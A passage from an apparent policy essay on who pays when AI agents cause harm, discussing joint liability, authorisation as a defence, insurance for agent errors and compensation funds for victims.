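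Dividing liability among everyone who contributed to the harm seems fairer to the companies. If a court found the developer 40% responsible and the deployer 60%, each would pay that share of the damages. But a pensioner should not have to sue two companies and pay experts to argue about percentages, especially if one of the companies is abroad or bankrupt.

Under the Directive, when several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then settle their shares. A similar rule for agents would make the deployer pay the user first, much as a motor insurer pays the victims of a self-driving car. The rule could apply to a defined set of errors, such as exceeding the user's permission or skipping a required check, while ordinary contract law would cover agents' choices that merely disappoint the user. Users who ignored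 a clear warning would still receive less. Deployers that cannot recover money from developers would have a strong reason to negotiate better contracts or choose other models.

### Should authorisation be a defence?

A company whose agent has passed an official examination might argue that it should not have to pay for harm the agent causes. Courts have sometimes accepted this argument for other products. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a patient whose balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure could not bring his claims under state law, because the FDA had approved the device through its most demanding process. A year later, in *Wyeth v Levine*, the court let a patient who had lost an arm sue a drug company, although the FDA had approved the drug's label.

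The best argument for the defence is that an authority has already weighed the benefits of a product against its risks. If juries can reach a different conclusion after every accident, companies may keep useful products off the market. The defence would also give companies a reason to apply for voluntary authorisation. Meta might have been keener to test Muse in the UK's sandbox if a good result had protected it from claims.

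But authorities decide on limited evidence. A pilot with 500 patients and no serious events is compatible with serious harm to six patients in every thousand, and authorising the agent does not decide that those six should pay for their own injuries. The company also keeps learning about its agent after authorisation, and it should have a reason to act on what it learns. Letting it use authorisation as a defence would be particularly unfair in a sandbox, where the purpose of authorisation is to find out whether the system is safe. Utah's agreement with Doctronic sensibly preserves patients' existing legal remedies.

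The EU's Directive allows manufacturers only a narrow defence, which applies if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, for instance if the law required that design. Permission to sell the product is not a defence. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page proposes keeping the UK's existing defences, which include a similar one, and updating them for digital products.

This seems about right for compensation, and the company should pay for the flooded house despite its authorisation. There is a stronger case for considering authorisation when a court decides on punishment. A company that gave the authority honest information and followed its conditions has done much of what society asked of it, so a court could reasonably reduce a fine or refuse to award punitive damages. Compliance would also be some evidence of care in a negligence case.

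### Insurance

Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost. Insurance could do the same for agents' errors, and it would protect users when a deployer cannot afford to pay. Utah already requires companies in its prescribing pilots to have insurance or enough money of their own.

Insurers differ on whether to cover harm caused by AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. But in 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for businesses that face claims because their AI performs worse than expected. Such a policy might not pay a deployer whose agent made serious errors in 1% of cases when the insurer assessed it and still does,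 because the agent has performed as expected.

Insurers can also oversee agents, and they have money at stake. They could charge less for an agent that keeps good logs, has firm spending limits or cannot cancel a policy without a replacement. To set prices well, they need data on past claims, but little exists for agents, and a new model may make it out of date.

Correlated failures are harder to insure against. Car insurance works because most drivers don't crash on the same day. If a faulty update caused agents to cancel 5,000 home insurance policies in towns along one river, a single storm could produce hundreds of large claims. Insurers deal with similar risks from hurricanes by limiting how much they cover in one area and buying insurance of their own. They could likewise limit how many customers depend on the same model, or require deployers to release updates gradually.

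Some victims will still find that the deployer is bankrupt and its insurance has run out. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which is funded by insurers, has long compensated people injured by uninsured drivers. The EU's Product Liability Directive allows member states to set up schemes, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products who have nobody left to claim from. A levy on authorised deployers could pay for a similar fund for agents, which could compensate people for losing insurance cover as well as for physical damage such as broken pipes.
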